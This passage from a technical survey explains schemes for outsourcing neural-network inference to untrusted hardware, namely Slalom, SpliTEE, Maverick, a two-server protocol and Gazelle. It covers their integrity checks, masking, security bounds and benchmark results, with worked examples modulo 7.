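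The check takes three matrix-vector products, or 3n² multiplications, while the ordinary method of multiplying two matrices takes n³. For n = 1,000, that is 3 million multiplications instead of 1 billion. A correct product always passes, and repeating the check k times independently lowers the soundness error to 1/|S|^k.

For a single scan, though, a fully connected layer multiplies one vector by a matrix. The enclave would have to compute Ws for the check, which is as much work as computing xW. It could reuse Ws across a large batch of scans, but SGX enclaves had at most 128 MB of fast memory, too little for large batches. The check saves more work on convolutions, because they apply one small set of weights at many positions in the image, so a single Ws serves all of them.

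Slalom's solution is to compute Ws in advance. The weights stay the same from one scan to the next, and the enclave can keep secrets from the GPU. It therefore draws s once, computes s̃ = Ws, and stores both. When the GPU claims that y = xW, the enclave tests whether

y·s = x·s̃.

If the claim is true, both sides equal xWs. If it is false, the error e = y − xW is not zero, and the test passes only if e·s = 0, which again has probability at most 1/|S|. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each test takes 8,192 multiplications instead of nearly 17 million. The enclave also no longer needs to hold the weights, which cuts its memory use for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB. The test is reliable only if s stays secret, because a GPU with access to s could easily choose a nonzero error with e·s = 0.

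### Masking the activations

The check does nothing to hide the scan. For that, the enclave prepares a vector r of random field elements and the product u = rW before the scan arrives. It sends x + r, and the GPU returns

(x + r)W = xW + rW.

The enclave subtracts u to get xW. Since r is uniformly random, x + r reveals nothing about the scan. This masking works only for linear steps, because ReLU(x + r) − ReLU(r) does not in general equal ReLU(x). The non-linear steps therefore stay in the enclave.

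Each mask can be used only once. If the enclave used the same r for two scans x and x′, the GPU could subtract one message from the other and obtain x − x′. Every scan therefore needs a new r and a new u for every layer. The enclave has to compute u itself, because the GPU would learn r if it did the multiplication. This preparation takes as many multiplications as running the linear layers in the enclave, so Slalom with privacy does not reduce the total work. However, the enclave can do the preparation in advance, when it is less busy, which helps a clinic that sends its scans in bursts.

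The prepared values also take up space. The enclave can regenerate r from a short seed, but it has to store u, encrypted, in ordinary memory or on disk. VGG16's linear layers produce 13.6 million numbers per image, so at four bytes each the stored values take up about 54 MB for every scan. *DarKnight* (2020), a later scheme for private training and inference, objects mainly that these values either fill the enclave's memory or have to be decrypted after every linear layer. Masks prepared this way are also useless for training, because each update changes W and makes u obsolete. In *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024), Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues build masks more efficiently by adding up random selections from a fixed public pool, but Merbaum and colleagues show that these masks can leak linear combinations of the input's entries.

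### An example modulo 7

Let p = 7, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let x = (1, 2). Slalom writes x to the left of W, so each entry of the output is the dot product of x and a column of W. The true output is (1·1 + 2·3, 1·2 + 2·4) = (7, 10), which is (0, 3) modulo 7.

Before x arrives, the enclave draws the mask r = (5, 1) and the check vector s = (2, 5). It computes

u = rW = (8, 14) = (1, 0) and s̃ = Ws = (12, 26) = (5, 5).

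When x arrives, the enclave sends x + r = (6, 3). An honest GPU returns (15, 24) = (1, 3), and the enclave subtracts u to get y = (0, 3). It then computes y·s = 0·2 + 3·5 = 15 = 1 and x·s̃ = 1·5 + 2·5 = 15 = 1. The two values match, so the enclave accepts the result.

If the GPU adds 1 to the first entry and returns (2, 3), the enclave gets the wrong answer (1, 3) after unmasking. It then computes y·s = 2 + 15 = 17 = 3, which is not 1, and aborts.

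If the GPU instead adds 1 to both entries, it returns (2, 4) and the enclave unmasks this to (1, 4). Now y·s = 2 + 20 = 22 = 1, and the enclave accepts a wrong answer. This happens because the error is (1, 1) and the entries of s add up to 7, which is 0 in this field. The entries add up to 0 in exactly seven of the 49 vectors that the enclave could have drawn, so the GPU had a 1 in 7 chance of success. Every other non-zero error also passes for exactly seven of the 49 vectors, so the soundness error of the check is 1/7.

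### The theorem and its numbers

Tramèr and Boneh aim for a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer. A single check cannot reach this because the field has fewer than 2²⁴ elements, so they use two checks per layer (k = 2), with entries of s between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, which makes |S| just over 2²⁰. Keeping the entries this small also saves time, because each product is below 2⁴³ and the processor can add about a thousand of them exactly in double precision before reducing modulo p.

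Their main result, Theorem 3.2, concerns a network with n linear layers and random values from a pseudorandom generator with security parameter λ. Slalom is then a secure outsourcing scheme between the TEE and the untrusted processor, with input privacy and with t-integrity for

t = n/|S|^k + negl(λ).

The minus sign before the last term in the paper should be a plus sign. With truly random numbers, the bound is n/|S|^k. A pseudorandom generator can only help the GPU cheat, by an amount that is negligible if the generator is secure, so that amount must be added to the bound.

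The paper's integrity proof adds up the soundness errors of the n layers. For 50 layers, the total is 50/2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 22 billion. This overstates the risk, because the enclave stops at the first failed check. A cheating GPU must therefore get its first false product accepted, and the chance of that is at most 1/|S|^k, or about 1 in a trillion, for any number of layers.

The privacy proof replaces the pseudorandom masks with truly random ones. Every message to the GPU is then uniformly random, so the GPU's view has the same distribution for any two scans. The clinic gets both guarantees if the enclave is secure. When the server owns the network, the enclave sends the clinic a commitment to F along with the output, and the clinic learns nothing else about the weights.

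### What the GPU learns from a rejection

The enclave may use the same secret s for every layer and every scan, which saves memory and preparation. After each reply, the GPU can detect whether the enclave continues, and that decision depends on s.

Suppose the GPU returns the correct vector plus an error e. Unmasking doesn't change e, so the enclave compares (xW + e)·s with xWs and accepts exactly when e·s = 0. Since this condition doesn't involve x or r, the GPU can learn something about s from a rejection but nothing about the scan. In the earlier example of a clinic that encrypts its scan pixel by pixel, an abort revealed whether a pixel was zero. Tramèr and Boneh's privacy proof covers only the masked vectors, but it can be extended to aborts because a simulator can draw its own s and imitate the enclave's decisions without the scan.

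The GPU can use what it learns about s to cheat. Modulo 7, every nonzero two-entry error is a multiple of one of eight vectors: (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (1, 6). Unless s is (0, 0), exactly one of these eight passes the check, so a GPU that tries them in turn finds it within eight attempts. It can then add this error, or any multiple of it, to every product that the enclave checks with the same s, whatever the input.

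With the real parameters the search takes much longer. Until its first success the GPU has seen only rejections, so it gains nothing by adapting and could have written down its whole list of errors in advance. Each error on the list passes with probability at most 1/|S|^k. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is therefore at most

N/|S|^k, or about N/2⁴⁰.

The GPU's chance of success is about 1 in a million after a million attempts, about 0.09% after a billion, and about 9% after a hundred billion. This is a mild form of the rejection problem that Parno and colleagues described, because the chance grows only in proportion to the number of attempts and every failed attempt reveals that the GPU is cheating. Merbaum and colleagues still count the leak against Slalom because it limits how many queries can safely use one secret.

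An honest GPU never causes a rejection, so the enclave could draw a new s after each rejection without adding work in normal operation. This would prevent the GPU from narrowing down its search. If an error passed the check, however, the GPU could keep using it, because the enclave would not have detected it. To limit that damage, the enclave would have to replace s at regular intervals and recompute Ws for every layer.

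### Speed on 2018 hardware

Tramèr and Boneh ran their tests on an Intel Core i7-6700 desktop processor, with a single thread in the SGX enclave and an Nvidia TITAN XP as the untrusted GPU. The networks classified photographs from ImageNet. The table gives images per second relative to running the same network entirely in the enclave.

| Network | With integrity | With integrity and input privacy |
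|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet, simplified variant | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

The simplified MobileNet leaves out some non-linear steps so that the enclave can check two linear steps as one. The standard version sped up only 3.6 times with integrity checking. MobileNet's designers had already minimized the computation in each layer, and checking takes at least two multiplications for every input and output, so outsourcing saved less computation.

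VGG16 shows the largest gain partly because its weights do not fit in the enclave's memory, which slows the baseline. On the same processor outside SGX, where this memory limit does not apply, Slalom was still up to 19.5 times as fast as the baseline for VGG16 with integrity alone and 8.1 times as fast with both integrity and privacy.

The privacy figures exclude the time to prepare the masks, which takes the enclave about as long as computing the linear layers. A service that receives scans around the clock would have no idle time for this preparation and would lose the speed advantage. The private ResNet runs also lacked properly constructed unmasking values. These runs performed all the required operations, so their timings are informative, but they do not demonstrate a working private ResNet.

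Slalom was still slower than an unprotected GPU. With integrity alone, it processed about 58 MobileNet images per second, 3.6 times the baseline, while the unprotected GPU processed 900. The GPU accounted for at most a tenth of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would have made little difference.

### Slalom among its alternatives

Tramèr and Boneh compare five ways to outsource a network. Two use only cryptography: *SafetyNets*, which proves that the output is correct, and Gazelle (2018), which computes on encrypted inputs. Speeds are again relative to running the whole network in the enclave.

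| Approach | Integrity | Input privacy | Model hidden from the server | Model hidden from the client | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafetyNets* | yes | no | no | no | at most 1/200 |
| Gazelle | no | yes, with preparation | no | yes | at most 1/1000 |
| Whole network in the enclave | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Whole network on an unprotected GPU | no | no | no | yes | at least 50 |
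| Slalom | yes | yes, with preparation | no | yes | 4 to 20 |

Slalom loses the model privacy that the enclave alone provides, because the GPU must have the weights. A clinic that wants to keep its own classifier private would have to run it entirely in the enclave.

The table also compares systems that require different kinds of trust. SafetyNets and Gazelle do not depend on trusted hardware, while Slalom's integrity and input privacy both depend on SGX working as intended. Researchers had already published several attacks on SGX by 2018.

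### SpliTEE: noise in place of exact masks

In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) apply the same division of labour to language models. Their TEE is a whole virtual machine isolated by Intel TDX, a successor to SGX, and it sends most of the matrix products to an unprotected GPU. They keep the network in floating-point arithmetic instead of converting it to whole numbers, and add random noise η from a normal distribution to the activations x. The GPU returns W(x + η), and the TEE subtracts a precomputed Wη. They assume the GPU is semi-honest, so they omit Freivalds' check and provide no integrity.

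Subtracting the noise leaves rounding errors, because floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits. If a computer keeps seven digits, 0.1234567 + 5000 becomes 5000.123, and subtracting 5000 leaves 0.123. Larger noise therefore makes the outputs less accurate. One matrix product in each layer would need noise so large that the errors would drastically change the model's answers, so it stays in the TEE.

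With two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, this arrangement was about twice as fast as running everything in the TEE. Generating 800 tokens with Qwen3-4B took 36 seconds instead of almost 83. The arrangement was also up to 43% faster than a version of Slalom that the team adapted to language models, again without the check. At the team's standard noise level, 84 of 100 replies were identical to the unprotected model's, while none of the adapted Slalom's were. This difference reflects rounding more than exact masks, since the adaptation kept Slalom's 8-bit scheme and a prime of about 10 million. Merbaum and colleagues, who also compute in a finite field but use a 31-bit prime and adaptive rounding, changed their models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) by at most 0.2%.

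The privacy guarantee, unlike Slalom's, is a form of differential privacy, which limits how much a noisy output can reveal about one item of data, here one token of the prompt. The standard deviation of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is an upper bound on the distance between any two vectors that could stand in for that token, and ε sets the level of privacy. Telling which of two tokens is behind a masked vector is then at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean ε, both with standard deviation 1. For ε = 1, the standard level, the best guess between two equally likely tokens is right at most 69% of the time, compared with 50% plus a negligible amount for Slalom's masks.

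The difference grows as the GPU receives more masked vectors. Over m vectors with independent noise, ε becomes √m·ε. For a prompt of 100 tokens, it rises from 1 to 10, at which point the guarantee allows for an observer who can almost always tell two prompts apart. The GPU also receives masked vectors several times in every layer, and again for every token of the reply. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a precise guarantee would have to include all of these, but they state theirs for a single matrix product because the full sum would require an "overwhelming amount of noise". Slalom's guarantee covers the entire exchange because each mask hides everything about its vector.

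The case for SpliTEE's privacy therefore rests mainly on an experiment. The team trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the vectors that the GPU receives. Without noise, the reconstructions scored about 80% for similarity in meaning to the originals. With noise at ε = 1, they scored about 5% and shared fewer words with the originals than two unrelated prompts share with each other. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 and succeeded only at 2,500, which suggests that the worst-case formula greatly overstates the risk to real prompts. But the attacker trained on only 1,800 prompts and did not combine vectors across layers or across successive tokens of a reply. An attacker who did so would have much more information, and the stated guarantee does not cover that case.

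## A weak client using an open-weight language model (Maverick and a two-server protocol, 2026)

Slalom needs a trusted enclave next to the untrusted GPU. A clinic that wants a large open-weight model to write its referral letters may have only a laptop and a rented remote server. The laptop must then take the enclave's place, checking every matrix product and, if the server must not be able to read the patient's notes, masking every input.

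In Slalom, the enclave can check a product y = Mx (the vector is now on the right of the matrix) with little computation only because it has already multiplied a secret vector by M. Each mask requires another such product, and replacing the secret means going through the whole model again. A laptop that could compute all those products would not need a server.

Maverick (Merbaum et al., September 2026) uses error-correcting codes to reduce both overheads. It works with public models, so anyone can do the computationally heavy preparation and anyone else can recheck it.

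### Sparse challenges and why they fail alone

An obvious way to save work is to test only a few rows. The client draws a challenge e, a vector with just t nonzero entries at random positions, and tests whether

eᵀy = (eᵀM)x.

The superscript T turns a column into a row, so eᵀM is a weighted sum of t rows of M. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and t = 31, computing this sum takes about 130 times less work than using every row.

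But if the server falsifies a single entry of y, the client notices only when e has a nonzero entry at the same position, which happens with probability 31/4,096, or less than 1%. Falsifying one entry may be enough to change the output. The last product in a forward pass gives a score to every possible next token, so the server can choose the next word of the letter by raising one score.

Maverick therefore uses a linear code to spread out any error before the client checks for it. The code turns a vector v of m numbers into a longer vector Gᵀv of N numbers, called a codeword, where G is a fixed public matrix. The code has relative distance δ if every nonzero v produces a codeword with at least δN nonzero entries. Encoding is linear, so the codeword of the claimed y minus the codeword of the correct Mx is the codeword of the error. If y is wrong anywhere, the two codewords differ in at least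 a fraction δ of their positions, and the client can compare them at t random positions.

To do so, the client needs entries of GᵀMx without computing Mx. The preparation supplies them through the matrix Q = GᵀM, and the test becomes

(eᵀQ)x = eᵀ(Gᵀy).

As in the earlier example modulo 7, let M have the rows (1, 3) and (2, 4) and let x = (1, 2), so the correct answer is y = (0, 3). The code maps a pair (a, b) to the seven values a + bj for j = 0, 1, …, 6. Unless a and b are both zero, at most one of these values is zero, so δ = 6/7. Row j of Q is the first row of M plus j times the second, so row 3 is (7, 15) = (0, 1).

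If the client picks position 3, it computes 0·1 + 1·2 = 2 from its input and 0 + 3·3 = 9 = 2 from the server's answer, and accepts. If the server returns (1, 3), the second calculation gives 1 + 9 = 10 = 3, and the client rejects. The false answer (1, 4) has the error (1, 1), whose codeword 1 + j is zero only at j = 6, so the client misses it only if it picks position 6.

### The bound and its numbers

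Merbaum and colleagues prove that one such test accepts a wrong answer with probability at most

(1 − δ)^t + 1/(|F| − 1),

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. The two terms correspond to the two ways in which a test can fail. All t positions may fall where the codewords agree, which has probability at most (1 − δ)^t. Or some positions fall where the codewords differ, but the weighted differences happen to add up to zero. The weights are random nonzero field elements, so this has probability at most 1/(|F| − 1).

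Their field has 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1, or about 2 billion, elements. With δ = 1/2 and t = 31, the terms are 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a single test misses a wrong answer at most about once in a billion times. Two independent tests bring the bound to 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁹, well below the target of 2⁻⁴⁰. Over the roughly 77,000 products in a 300-token referral letter, the bounds add up to about 7 in 10¹⁴. (The formula in the paper's theorem would give t = 41 here, because it takes a maximum where the proof needs only a minimum.)

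Encoding must also be fast. In their tests on single products, the team used repeat-accumulate-accumulate codes, which repeat the entries, shuffle them, multiply them by random constants and form running totals. This takes only a few operations per entry. Because the construction is random, a particular code may have less than the intended distance, and the small probability of this adds to the soundness error. The example modulo 7 uses a Reed–Solomon code, which always has its full distance.

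On one processor thread, multiplying a vector by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix took 8.2 milliseconds, and checking the result took 0.9 milliseconds. A one-time preparation of the matrix for checking and masking took 7.9 seconds. For matrices with about 1,000 rows or fewer, checking and masking together took longer than the multiplication. In a larger field, Maverick took 0.42 seconds for a matrix with 4,096 rows, while a general-purpose proof of the type that recent verifiable machine-learning systems use took 82 seconds.

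### Cheap masks and the leak in Slalom at the Carnival

Slalom has to compute a full product with the weights for each mask because it draws the mask uniformly at random. Bruhns and colleagues tried to avoid this computation by assembling masks from a public pool. The GPU draws 453 random vectors r₁, …, r₄₅₃ once and computes their products with the weights. For each new mask, the enclave flips a coin for every vector in the pool and adds up the selected vectors. It then adds up the matching products to get the value that removes the mask. The enclave therefore needs only additions, and it can use the same pool for many inputs. Bruhns and colleagues estimated that this would make preparation 2.2 to 11 times as fast as Slalom's, based on a benchmark in which an Nvidia H100 GPU multiplied matrices 1,000 to 5,000 times as fast as an SGX enclave.

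Their privacy proof assumes that the subset-sum problem is hard, meaning that someone given a list of numbers and the total of a secret selection can't easily find a selection with that total. They chose a list length of 453 because the best known attack at that length takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. But that estimate is for lists of single numbers, and in the protocol one selection masks every entry of a long vector, which gives the server thousands of linear equations to work with.

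Merbaum and colleagues show how a semi-honest server can exploit this. Every mask is a sum of vectors that the server knows, and for inputs with 4,096 entries, 453 vectors cannot span the whole space. By Gaussian elimination, the server finds a matrix Π with Πrᵢ = 0 for every vector in the pool. Applied to the masked input x̂, it gives

Πx̂ = Π(x + mask) = Πx.

The mask disappears, and the server has 4,096 − 453 = 3,643 linear equations about the entries of x. For example, suppose that modulo 7 the pool contains only the vector (5, 1). For the input (1, 2), the client sends either (1, 2) or (6, 3). The server learns that x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 in both cases, because adding the vector changes this sum by 5 + 2·1 = 7, which is 0 modulo 7. This violates the definition of input privacy, since the server can easily distinguish two inputs with different values of Πx.

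### Masks from learning parity with noise

Maverick also makes its mask by adding public vectors, but its pool contains more vectors than each vector has entries. For inputs with 4,096 entries, the pool contains 32,768 vectors, which form the columns of a code matrix Gₓ. The client picks 157 of them at random, multiplies each by a random nonzero field element and adds the results. The sum is the mask Gₓe, where e is a sparse vector. Since the pool spans the whole space, no nonzero matrix Π maps every vector in the pool to zero.

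To remove the mask, the client needs MGₓe. The preparation includes the matrix P = MGₓ, so the client only combines 157 columns of P. This takes about 26 times less work than multiplying a uniformly random mask by M.

These masks are not uniformly random. Specifying one takes about 6,300 bits, while specifying an arbitrary vector of 4,096 field elements takes about 127,000, so only a minute fraction of all vectors can occur as masks. Privacy depends on the assumption that no efficient program can tell the difference:

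(Gₓ, Gₓe) ≈ (Gₓ, u),

where u is uniformly random. This is one form of the assumption known as learning parity with noise (LPN). In its more familiar form, the task is to distinguish a random codeword with a few corrupted entries from a completely random vector.

The evidence for the assumption is that known attacks have failed. According to Merbaum and colleagues, all practical attacks known for suitable codes look for a weighted sum of the mask's entries that takes some value too often. A code with a large relative distance keeps this bias small, and the team chose the number 157 accordingly. It is still a conjecture that their codes resist every efficient attack. Reed–Solomon codes are very good for checking but useless for masking, because a fast decoding algorithm would let the server recover e.

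### Soundness and client privacy for one product

To outsource one masked product, the client sends x̂ = x + Gₓe and receives ŷ, which should equal Mx̂. It checks ŷ against x̂ and computes y = ŷ − Pe. Because Pe = MGₓe, the error y − Mx equals ŷ − Mx̂, so y is wrong only if ŷ is wrong, and the soundness bound for the unmasked check still applies. Soundness here is statistical, as defined earlier, so it holds even against servers with unlimited computing power.

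Client privacy requires a simulator that imitates the server's view without knowing x:

Sim(1^λ, 1^κ, M) ≈ (pp, M, x̂),

where pp stands for the public results of the preparation. The simulator prepares M in the usual way and replaces x̂ with a uniformly random vector. Under the LPN assumption, no efficient program can detect the replacement. A server with unlimited computing power could detect it by trying every sparse e until x̂ − Gₓe looked like plausible activations.

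### Checking the answer when the server sees the prompt

If the clinic's text is not sensitive, Maverick can leave out the masks and nearly all of the interaction. The client sends its prompt, and the server runs the whole model, returning every token with the result of every matrix product. The client repeats the non-linear steps on these results to get the input to each product. It then checks the products and that the server chose the token with the highest score. The exchange takes one round trip, however long the reply.

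The laptop and the server's GPU must produce exactly the same digits in the non-linear steps. Merbaum and colleagues build these steps from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, and they fix the order of the operations. An industry standard prescribes the exact rounded result of each operation.

The client can also combine checks. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 claims about each weight matrix. The client multiplies each claim by a secret random number, adds the results and checks only the total. If any claim is false, the errors cancel out in the total with probability 1/|F|. Checking a second total with new random numbers lowers this probability to about 2⁻⁶².

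The team tested this mode with Qwen3-32B and the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. The servers were in data centres about 10 milliseconds away, over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. For comparison, the team ran Qwen3-32B on the clients themselves with llama.cpp, a widely used program for local inference.

| Client | Model | Server | Tokens per second | Speed relative to running locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
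| Laptop, 30 GB of memory, no separate GPU | Qwen3-32B | one A100 | 8 | more than 200 times |
| Desktop with a 16 GB GPU | Qwen3-32B | one A100 | 18 | 81 to 110 times |
| Laptop | Llama 4 | four H200s | 7 to 15 | cannot run locally |
| Desktop | Llama 4 | four H200s | 24 to 33 | cannot run locally |

The speedups are so large because Qwen3-32B does not fit in either client's memory, so each forward pass has to read part of the model from disk. The laptop needed close to an hour for 128 tokens. The speedups would be considerably smaller on a client with enough memory. FlashProve, a zero-knowledge proof system, took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove a single token of the same Llama 4 model.

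Most of the overhead of Maverick's checking is network traffic. For Qwen3-32B, the server sends the laptop about 13.8 MB per generated token, so a 300-token letter requires a download of about 4 GB. The products for the prompt also cross the network, at roughly 13 MB per token, so 1,000 tokens of patient notes take nearly two minutes to process before the reply begins. The desktop avoids this delay for Qwen3-32B by processing the prompt itself, one layer at a time, from a 31 GB copy of the weights on its disk. It also computes some of the later products on its own GPU, which halves the traffic. Llama 4 generates less traffic per token despite its size, because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

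How much the client stores depends on whether it reuses its challenges. In the runs in the table, it computed eᵀQ in advance for each matrix and kept the result, so it could delete the weights. The laptop needed 1.65 GB for Qwen3-32B and 3.3 GB for Llama 4. But rejections gradually reveal a reused challenge to the server, as in Slalom, so the client must replace the challenge when it catches the server cheating.

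To make new challenges quickly, the client has to store Q, which takes 256 GB for Qwen3-32B. Replacing all the challenges then requires reading only 747 MB and takes about 1.5 seconds, so the desktop could do it in the background during every request. Slalom's method, which reads all 32 GB of weights, took more than 7 seconds.

### Hiding the prompt as well

A client can remove a mask only after a linear step, so to hide its prompt it has to receive, unmask and process the result of each matrix product before it can send the input for the next. Merbaum and colleagues stack matrices that act on the same input, which cuts the exchanges per token from 449 to 257 for Qwen3-32B. At 10 milliseconds each, the exchanges for a 300-token letter would still take the clinic's laptop almost 13 minutes.

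The team therefore tested the privacy mode inside one machine, with one H200 GPU as the trusted client and another as the untrusted server. In practice, the trusted GPU could run inside a TEE, much as in Slalom, but the clinic would again have to trust the hardware. This setup generated 18 to 22 tokens per second with Qwen2.5-72B. MOSAIC, another system for trusted and untrusted GPUs in the same data centre, generated about 1.8 tokens per second on one trusted and three untrusted H200s.

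Unlike Maverick, MOSAIC also hides the model from the untrusted GPUs, but it does not check their results. Maverick prepared its masks in advance, so its times exclude that step, while MOSAIC's include it. Even so, much of the gap comes from the untrusted GPUs, which took 479 milliseconds per token in MOSAIC and 22 in Maverick.

Storage is a greater obstacle than speed. With the codes from the single-product tests, the matrix P contains eight field elements, or 32 bytes, for every weight, which comes to about a terabyte for a model with 32 billion parameters. As in Slalom, the values that remove prepared masks also take up space, about 19 MB per token for Qwen3-32B.

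In the speed test, the client postponed its checks until the end of the reply. This delay can leak information in a way that the privacy definition for a single product does not cover. A malicious server could alter a result and count how many more tokens the client generates before it stops. That number may depend on the hidden text, and the server learns it before the client rejects the reply. Checking each token before starting the next would prevent this leak.

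Merbaum and colleagues also describe a version for clients that own the model and want to hide it, but they do not measure it. The client uploads M + M′, where M′ looks random but has a secret structure that makes it quick to multiply by. The preparation then involves secrets, so each client has to do it alone.

### The loss from rounding

Maverick chooses its rounding so that no result can wrap around the field, whereas Slalom relies on its results staying within range. Maverick stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127. It finds the row of the matrix with the largest sum of absolute values and scales the inputs so that even this row's result cannot exceed half the field size. With a row of 5,000 weights, all at the maximum, inputs could still range from −1,585 to 1,585.

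The client converts each result back to floating point before the next non-linear step, so the numbers do not grow from layer to layer. Rounding raised perplexity from 7.9435 to 7.9464 for Qwen3-32B and from 3.6744 to 3.6748 for Qwen2.5-72B. Perplexity fell slightly for Llama 4, from 5.1508 to 5.1414.

### Two servers that must not collude

A client can also hide its prompt by using two servers. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol in which the client can check the result and neither server learns anything about the client's queries. Both servers may be malicious, but they must not collude.

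With a second server, the client can hide its input by splitting it into random shares. Modulo 7, for example, it can split x = (1, 2) into (6, 3) and (2, 6) and send one share to each server. The servers multiply their shares by the matrix M from before and return (1, 3) and (6, 0), which add up to the correct answer (0, 3). Each share on its own is uniformly random, and the client never has to multiply a mask by M, because the second server does it. A complete protocol must also handle the non-linear steps and detect wrong answers.

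Gupta and colleagues report that their protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, the best earlier system for private language-model inference, which does not check answers. The servers do no more work than ordinary inference requires. To use Llama 2-70B, the client needs 179 MB of storage, which would fit on a smartphone, compared with 140 GB for running the model locally.

No cryptographic test can show that the servers aren't sharing what they receive, because the client sees the same messages and answers either way. The clinic has to judge from outside the protocol whether the two operators are really independent. Separate owners help, but a single intruder, court order or shared hosting company could still expose both halves. The halves must also stay separate indefinitely. If both servers keep their records and one company later buys the other, it can reconstruct old prompts.

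To check the integrity of results, the client uses information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. Merbaum and colleagues point out that this requires a trusted setup, and that whoever carries it out must not collude with the server doing the computation. This could be a problem when the company that releases a model also sells access to it. Maverick does not have this requirement, because its published preparation contains no secret.

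| | Maverick | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | one | two |
| Condition for input privacy | LPN assumption | the servers do not collude |
| Preparation of the check | public, and anyone can redo it | trusted party that must not collude with the computing server |
| Soundness | statistical | computational |
| Client storage | 1.65 GB for Qwen3-32B without privacy, 256 GB more for quick new challenges | 179 MB for Llama 2-70B |

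The difference in soundness probably matters less to a clinic than the difference in trust, because a dishonest setup could undermine the check without any breakthrough in cryptography. If the clinic has only a laptop or a phone, the two-server protocol is the better choice for input privacy, since Maverick's privacy mode needs a large store of prepared data and a very fast connection. The clinic would then have to find two operators it trusts never to pool their records.

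## Encrypted inference that hides the input but does not check the answer (Gazelle and its successors)

Gupta and colleagues hide a prompt by splitting it between two servers, and they rely on public weights. But a clinic often deals with a single company that owns the classifier, runs the only server and wants to keep the weights secret. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) addresses this case. Its example is a hospital that has trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy from retinal images. The hospital wants to sell predictions without revealing the network, and for legal liability reasons it may prefer never to see its customers' images.

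Gazelle therefore aims to provide input privacy, and model privacy against the client, with a single server and no trusted hardware. It does not save the client any work. A clinic could run the paper's small image classifiers far faster on its own computer if it had the weights.

### Encryption for the sums, garbled circuits for the comparisons

In principle, a server can evaluate a whole network on an encrypted scan using only homomorphic encryption. CryptoNets, a 2016 system, used this approach, but its designers had to replace ReLU with squaring and retrain the network, and classifying one handwritten digit took 297.5 seconds. Garbled circuits, which let two parties evaluate any function on their joint data, handle ReLU well. But the parties must exchange data for every elementary operation, and a large linear layer has millions of them. Juvekar and colleagues use homomorphic encryption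 for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the rest, which cuts the time per digit to 30 milliseconds.

The encryption can then be simpler. The server can add encrypted numbers, multiply them by numbers it knows and rearrange them, but it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. These operations are enough for a linear layer because the server knows the weights. One ciphertext holds 2,048 numbers, and each operation acts on all of them at once.

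For example, let the weight matrix W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, −1), and let the encrypted vector be (1, 2). The server multiplies each entry of the vector by the matching entry of W's diagonal, (1, −1), to get (1, −2). It then swaps the entries of the original vector to get (2, 1), multiplies by the other diagonal, (1, 0), to get (2, 0), and adds the two results to get the correct product, (3, −2). The server works on ciphertexts throughout. A refined version of this method multiplies a 128 × 1,024 matrix by an encrypted vector in about 16 milliseconds.

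Each ciphertext also contains a small random error, called noise, which the encryption needs for its security. The noise grows with every operation. Once it passes a limit, about 2³⁹ with Gazelle's parameters, decryption gives a wrong result.

In a garbled circuit, one party (the garbler) draws two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each combination of input labels, which makes four ciphertexts for an AND gate. The other party (the evaluator) holds one label per input wire, so it can decrypt only one ciphertext per gate. It proceeds gate by gate to the output without learning which bits the intermediate labels represent. The evaluator gets the labels for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver takes one of a sender's two messages. The sender does not learn which message the receiver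 took, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

### One layer, step by step

Take the same layer modulo 7, with 4, 5 and 6 standing for −3, −2 and −1. For the input (1, 2), the linear part gives (3, −2) = (3, 5), and ReLU turns this into (3, 0). Gazelle computes it as follows:

1. The client encrypts (1, 2) and sends it.
2. The server multiplies by W under encryption and obtains an encryption of (3, 5).
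3. The server draws a random mask r = (6, 1), adds it under encryption and returns the result. The client decrypts (2, 6), and the server keeps −r = (1, 6). The two parties now hold random shares that add up to (3, 5).
4. The parties run a garbled circuit. The client enters (2, 6), and the server enters (1, 6) and a new mask r′ = (2, 4). The circuit adds the shares, replaces negative entries with zero, and adds r′. The client receives (5, 4), and the server keeps −r′ = (5, 3).
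5. The client encrypts (5, 4) and sends it. The server adds (5, 3) under encryption and obtains an encryption of (3, 0), the input to the next layer.

(The paper omits the minus signs from the server's shares, but the shares add up correctly only with them.) The fresh encryption in step 5 also resets the noise, so the network can have any number of layers.

### What the security proof covers

Juvekar and colleagues define security by comparison with an ideal trusted party and assume that both parties are semi-honest. The server receives only ciphertexts and the messages of the garbled-circuit protocol, and the client sees intermediate values only under fresh masks. But the client holds the decryption key and could study the ciphertext noise for traces of the weights. The encryption scheme therefore needs function privacy, which means that a result reveals nothing about the computation except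 its value, even to someone with the key.

The client learns the number of layers and how many values each one has. It does not learn the weights, the size of the convolution filters, or which layers are convolutions. The server learns the size of the scan.

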